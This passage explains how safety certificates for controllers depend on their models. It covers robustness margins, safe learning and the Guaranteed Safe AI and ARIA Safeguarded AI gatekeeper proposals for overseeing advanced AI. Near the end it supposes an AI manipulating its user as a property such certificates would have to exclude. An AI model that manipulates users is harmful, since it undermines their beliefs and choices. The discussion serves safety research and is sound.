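On three systems with two to four variables, the program placed between 88 and 97.7 per cent of the state space in one of the two classes. A cautious method that accepts only the certified cells therefore wrongly rejects at most 12 per cent of the space. For a five-variable bicycle model, the program had classified only 11.5 per cent after eight rounds of splitting, and the ninth exceeded the computer's 18 gigabytes of memory.

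Tabbara and colleagues also prove an error bound, which shrinks in proportion to the cell width when the dynamics do not stretch distances too much. With the discount factor and the finest uniform grid of their car example, the formula would give an error of about 1.8, which is larger than the obstacle's radius of 1.3. The gap that the program computes for each cell is far more informative, but it is a gap in safety margins. As the coasting example showed, a method can do well on certified states and still lose much of the low-cost action. To bound the performance loss, the optimistic model has to include the running cost.

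## What a certificate is worth when the model is wrong

A certificate proves that a strategy is safe, assuming the model contains every run of the real system. The proof cannot show that this assumption holds. Cautious rounding protects against errors introduced by replacing the model with a finite approximation, but if the model leaves out something the real system can do, the approximation leaves it out too, however fine the grid.

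Supporters of certificates think engineers can often make the model true by allowing for more behaviour than they expect. Critics answer that in open environments, a true model would have to allow for so much behaviour that engineers could not certify anything useful with it.

### Failures that leave the proof intact

The simplest failure is a disturbance larger than the model allows. In the system next x = 1.5x + u + w, the grid with cells of width 0.25 certifies [−0.75, 0.75) on the assumption that w never exceeds 0.1. Suppose a steady force keeps w at 0.15. From x = 0.74, a push to the left still leads to 0.76, which is outside the certified set. If the controller keeps pushing left, x moves to 0.79, 0.835 and 0.9025, and on the fifth step it leaves the safe range.

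A model can also lack a variable that matters, such as how familiar drivers are with self-driving cars. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of people who drive more aggressively around these cars once they are used to them. Leaving out familiarity is harmless if the model already permits every manoeuvre. The cruise-control model, for instance, lets the car in front choose any acceleration it is capable of. But that model contains no third car. If drivers get used to Ego and start pulling in three metres ahead of it, Ego violates its five-metre limit without having made any forbidden choice.

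Most symbolic methods guarantee safety only at the sampling instants, according to *Scalable and Approximation-Free Symbolic Control for Unknown Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Das, Sawarkar and Jagtap, 2026), so violations can occur between decisions. In the cruise control, for example, cars that are five metres apart at two successive decisions can be only four and a half metres apart at some moment between those decisions.

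Sensor error is most dangerous for a strategy that operates at the limits of what is safe. In the one-dimensional system, coasting is safe up to about 0.467. If x is 0.48 and the sensor reports 0.46, a controller that follows the exact table may coast, and x may rise to 0.82. The controllable set ends at 0.8, so the disturbance can then drive x out of range whatever the controller does. Overlapping cells prevent this if the engineer knows how large the error can be.

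An adversary may act through a channel that the model omits. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by the UK research agency ARIA, David Dalrymple points out that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires. Suppose a certified controller keeps a water tank from overflowing however consumption varies, and its proof assumes that the reported water level is correct to within a few centimetres. An attacker who gains access to the connection can report that the tank is nearly empty, so that the controller keeps filling it until it overflows. Such a false reading would almost never occur by accident, but that does not make an attack unlikely, because attackers look for the weakest point.

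### How large an error a strategy tolerates

An engineer who doubts the limit on w can design for a larger one, but has to guess how much larger. Guessing too high can reduce the number of certified cells. On the grid with cells of width 0.25, designing for disturbances of up to 0.15 leaves none. Ait Si, Girard and Saoud (2026), in *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers*, instead start from a finished table of allowed actions and calculate how much extra disturbance it tolerates.

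For each cell and allowed action, the program encloses the possible next states and measures the distance from this enclosure to the edge of the certified set. That distance is the *robustness margin*. An extra disturbance smaller than the margin still leaves the next state in a certified cell, so the induction over cells still holds and the table needs no change.

An older calculation required that the disturbance add no arrow to the finite model, so it stopped at the nearest cell that the enclosure did not already touch, even if that cell was certified. The table compares the two calculations for the right half of the one-dimensional system.

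| Cell | Allowed action | Next states | Older margin | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.25) | no push | [−0.1, 0.475) | 0.025 | 0.275 |
| [0, 0.25) | push left | [−0.6, −0.025) | 0.025 | 0.15 |
| [0.25, 0.5) | push left | [−0.225, 0.35) | 0.025 | 0.4 |
| [0.5, 0.75) | push left | [0.15, 0.725) | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Ait Si and colleagues tested their method on an object that must stay on a track 6 metres long, with speeds of up to 6 m/s in either direction. The controller sets the object's acceleration between −1 and 1 m/s² every half second. With 12,800 cells and five accelerations, the largest margin was 1.5, compared with 0.031 for the older calculation. A margin of 1.5 means the extra disturbance may shift the position by 1.5 metres and the speed by 1.5 m/s in one step. Finer grids increase the new margin, which was 0.9 with 1,600 cells. They tend to reduce the older one because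 smaller cells bring the next untouched cell closer.

A short calculation supports the figure of 1.5. The state that can withstand the largest disturbance is at rest in the middle of the track. A disturbance of size e can leave the object e metres nearer one end and moving towards it at e m/s. The object then needs another e²/2 metres to stop, so e + e²/2 can be at most 3, which gives e ≈ 1.65. The grid lowers this limit only slightly.

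However, the figure describes the best case. Across all states, the margins range from 0 to 1.5. If a disturbance is equally strong everywhere, the guarantee covers it only up to the smallest margin among the cell-action pairs the strategy may use, which is 0.025 in the table above. A controller can raise its tolerance by always choosing the action with the largest margin, but a low-cost strategy may need other actions. In one simulated run with a disturbance above the margin, the object left the certified region after two steps.

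Margins also cover other errors that shift the next state by a limited amount. If the true factor in the one-dimensional system is 1.52 instead of 1.5, the next state shifts by at most 0.02 × 0.75 = 0.015, which is less than the margin of 0.025. The certificate therefore still holds, as it does for any factor from 1.5 to about 1.53. Earlier work used margins for imperfect measurements, unmodelled dynamics and motion between samples. But no margin covers an attacker who can report any water level.

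Das and colleagues extend the guarantee to the times between decisions by enclosing the system's position in a moving ball. A grid-based strategy steers only the centre of the ball, which moves in a straight line between decisions. A second, continuous controller keeps the system inside the ball at every moment. In their pendulum example, the angle must stay within 0.2 radians of a reference position. The ball has a radius of 0.018 radians, so its centre must stay within 0.182. The design requires only limits on the forces, not the pendulum's exact equations. Gravity and the disturbance together exert at most 1.5 newton metres of torque, and the motor can exert 2. The guarantee fails if the real load exceeds those limits.

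### Certifying more as data arrive

A margin is useful only if the engineer knows roughly how wrong the model may be. Measurements taken while the system runs can make this estimate more precise. The program keeps every model that is consistent with the data and certifies only strategies that are safe under all of them.

Suppose the engineer knows only that the factor a in the one-dimensional system lies between 1.2 and 1.8, and that w never exceeds 0.1 in magnitude. The controllable set extends to 0.4/(a − 1) on each side, so a strategy that must be safe for every possible a can use only [−0.5, 0.5]. If a push of 0.5 to the left then takes the system from x = 0.5 to 0.2, we know that 0.5a + w = 0.7. This means a lies between 1.2 and 1.6, and the certified set grows to about [−0.667, 0.667]. If the true factor is 1.5, further data can extend the set towards [−0.8, 0.8] but not beyond it.

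Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, do this for systems whose whole law of motion f is unknown. A Gaussian process, the same kind of statistical model that SafeOpt uses, gives an estimate μ and an uncertainty σ for every combination z of state and action. After n updates, the program keeps every function f that satisfies

|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ √β·σ(z)

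for all z, in each component of the state, and for each of the n updates as well as the initial model. Because old inequalities stay in force, the set of models can only shrink.

The program certifies a strategy if, under every remaining model and every possible noise value, the system stays within its limits for the next H steps and ends in a set where it can remain safe. The certified strategies form an inner approximation of the truly safe ones. An outer approximation contains the strategies that are safe under at least one remaining model.

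To explore, the program looks for a certified strategy that, under at least one remaining model, reaches a state where the models still disagree. The learner gets a useful measurement if the system reaches that state, and otherwise can rule out the model under which it would have. The worst-case check keeps the system safe while it explores.

The guarantee has two parts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system obeys its limits at all times, including while it learns, and nobody has to return it to a starting position. After a finite number of updates, the certified strategies also effectively include every strategy that safe exploration can reach and that is safe on the real system with a margin ε, though the system may need a few extra steps to move to the right starting state. The engineer chooses ε, but noise sets a lower limit on it.

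These results assume that the noise is bounded, that the functions involved satisfy Lipschitz conditions, and that the system starts in a known safe set within which it can be steered from state to state. They also require a known bound B on the norm of f, which critics of SafeOpt say engineers cannot supply. Finally, f must not change over time. If drivers gradually adapt to self-driving cars, inequalities from early data may exclude the way they drive now.

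Safe strategies that are disconnected from the certified ones may never be found. Suppose a stunt rider is heading for a ditch. Below 20 km/h the motorcycle can stop in time, above 60 km/h it clears the ditch, and at any speed in between it falls in. Jumping at over 60 km/h is safe, but test runs at 20 km/h reveal little about what happens at 60, and the runs that would reveal it are unsafe. Prajapat and colleagues therefore guarantee finding a safe strategy only if a continuous path of safe strategies connects it to one already certified.

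With a more rigid model, a measurement can inform predictions at points further away. In the one-dimensional example, the model applies the same factor everywhere, so a measurement at 0.5 also improves the prediction at 0.7. But that inference is wrong if the real factor varies with x.

Checking every remaining model is usually intractable. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces them with M randomly drawn models and requires safety, with some tightening, under each. Its guarantee concerns expected cost per episode, so individual runs may still go badly. The proof needs at least one drawn model to be within a distance ζ of the truth, in every component of the state. For a state with d components, a single draw achieves this with a probability of at least

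exp(−d·(B²/2 + φ(ζ))),

where φ(ζ) grows as ζ shrinks. Even if φ(ζ) were zero, 99 per cent confidence with d = 4 and B = 2 would require about 14,000 models, and B = 4 would require more than 300 trillion. In the experiments, far fewer models were enough to find safe strategies, but the theorem does not cover such small samples.

Data can also show that a model is wrong. If the possible factors run from 1.2 to 1.6, a push to the left from x = 0.5 cannot lead to a state above 0.4. A next state of 0.45 proves that the range of factors or the limit on w is wrong. A monitor can then hand control to a backup if the backup can still save the system from its current state, which again requires a margin.

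### World models for advanced AI

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending certificates of this kind to advanced AI, under the name *guaranteed safe AI*. Their scheme has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a *specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a *verifier*, which supplies a proof or a probability bound that the system meets the specification in the world model.

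The definition requires the world model to include all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate them conservatively. This is the same requirement that an abstraction omit no possible transition, applied to the world outside the machine.

The largest public test of the idea is ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, planned a "gatekeeper" that would let an autonomous AI act only within agreed limits. Leading AI models would help experts write the world model, search for proofs and train controllers that a proof could cover. Because every certificate would depend on the world model, teams of people would have to audit it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists more than 20 theory projects, which all aim to find a mathematical language that can "soundly over approximate" many application areas. One project develops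 supermartingale certificates, which are closely related to the barrier functions that bound a probability of failure.

Ammann set out the programme's revised thesis in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. Its two main changes were to cancel the machine-learning part of the programme and to move the £18 million set aside for it to open-source tools for modelling and proof, because leading AI models had improved faster than expected. Dalrymple had explained in the ARIA interview that many of the skills a dedicated team would have developed now seemed likely to arrive anyway.

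The second change was in how the programme sought influence. It originally planned to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, so the programme aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Better cybersecurity is urgently needed because AI is also getting better at attacking computers, and there is a precedent. In a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, software components with proofs withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Dalrymple adds that results come faster in information technology. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between critical systems.

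Neither of them mentions that software also suits the method because a programming language defines what each instruction may do. This makes a sound model much easier to write for a program than for traffic or a patient. The plan in the thesis is still to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, where this advantage is smaller. Ammann expects that as computers do more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check. She also wants monitors that compare observations with the model while a system runs.

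### Can anyone model people soundly?

Critics doubt that the method can work for the systems where its supporters most want to use it. One critic, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted, makes this objection in the discussion of Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. He or she says that supporters point to closed, well-understood domains when asked about feasibility, but to advanced AI when arguing for importance. The same critic calls it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be both feasible and informative. Another critic asks how anyone would construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit that psychology.

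Ammann replies that a model has to be sound but need not be exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is sound if it does, even without predicting a particular value. Some critics also accuse supporters of promising failure rates of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe answers that the specification may limit a probability instead. This correction is fair, but it doesn't solve the problem of model error, because the bound on the probability is also relative to the model.

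It is easy to write a sound model of human behaviour, which is that people may do anything they are physically able to do. Whether that model is informative depends on the property to be proved. For the cruise control, it is enough to know how hard the car in front can brake, whatever the driver's reasons. But to prove that an AI never manipulates its user, the model has to relate messages to their effects on a person. If any message might have any effect, only a system that sends no messages can be certified. The critics' objection is therefore strong for requirements about people's beliefs and choices, and much weaker for requirements about physical quantities.

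A certificate depends on its model, so it makes sense to monitor the system at run time for evidence that the model is wrong. One critic also argues that such monitoring would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, and the word "guaranteed" makes it easy to mistake a certificate for one.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, suggests choosing requirements that avoid the hard modelling. His example is a machine that synthesises DNA. A biosafety board approves a list of sequences, and the proof has to show only that the machine never makes one that is not on the list, so nobody has to predict which sequences would harm people. A proof about the software is enough if an attacker can use only the machine's intended digital channels, but if the attacker can open the machine, the proof must model the hardware and what the attacker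 could do to it. Omohundro says this goes beyond today's common practice.
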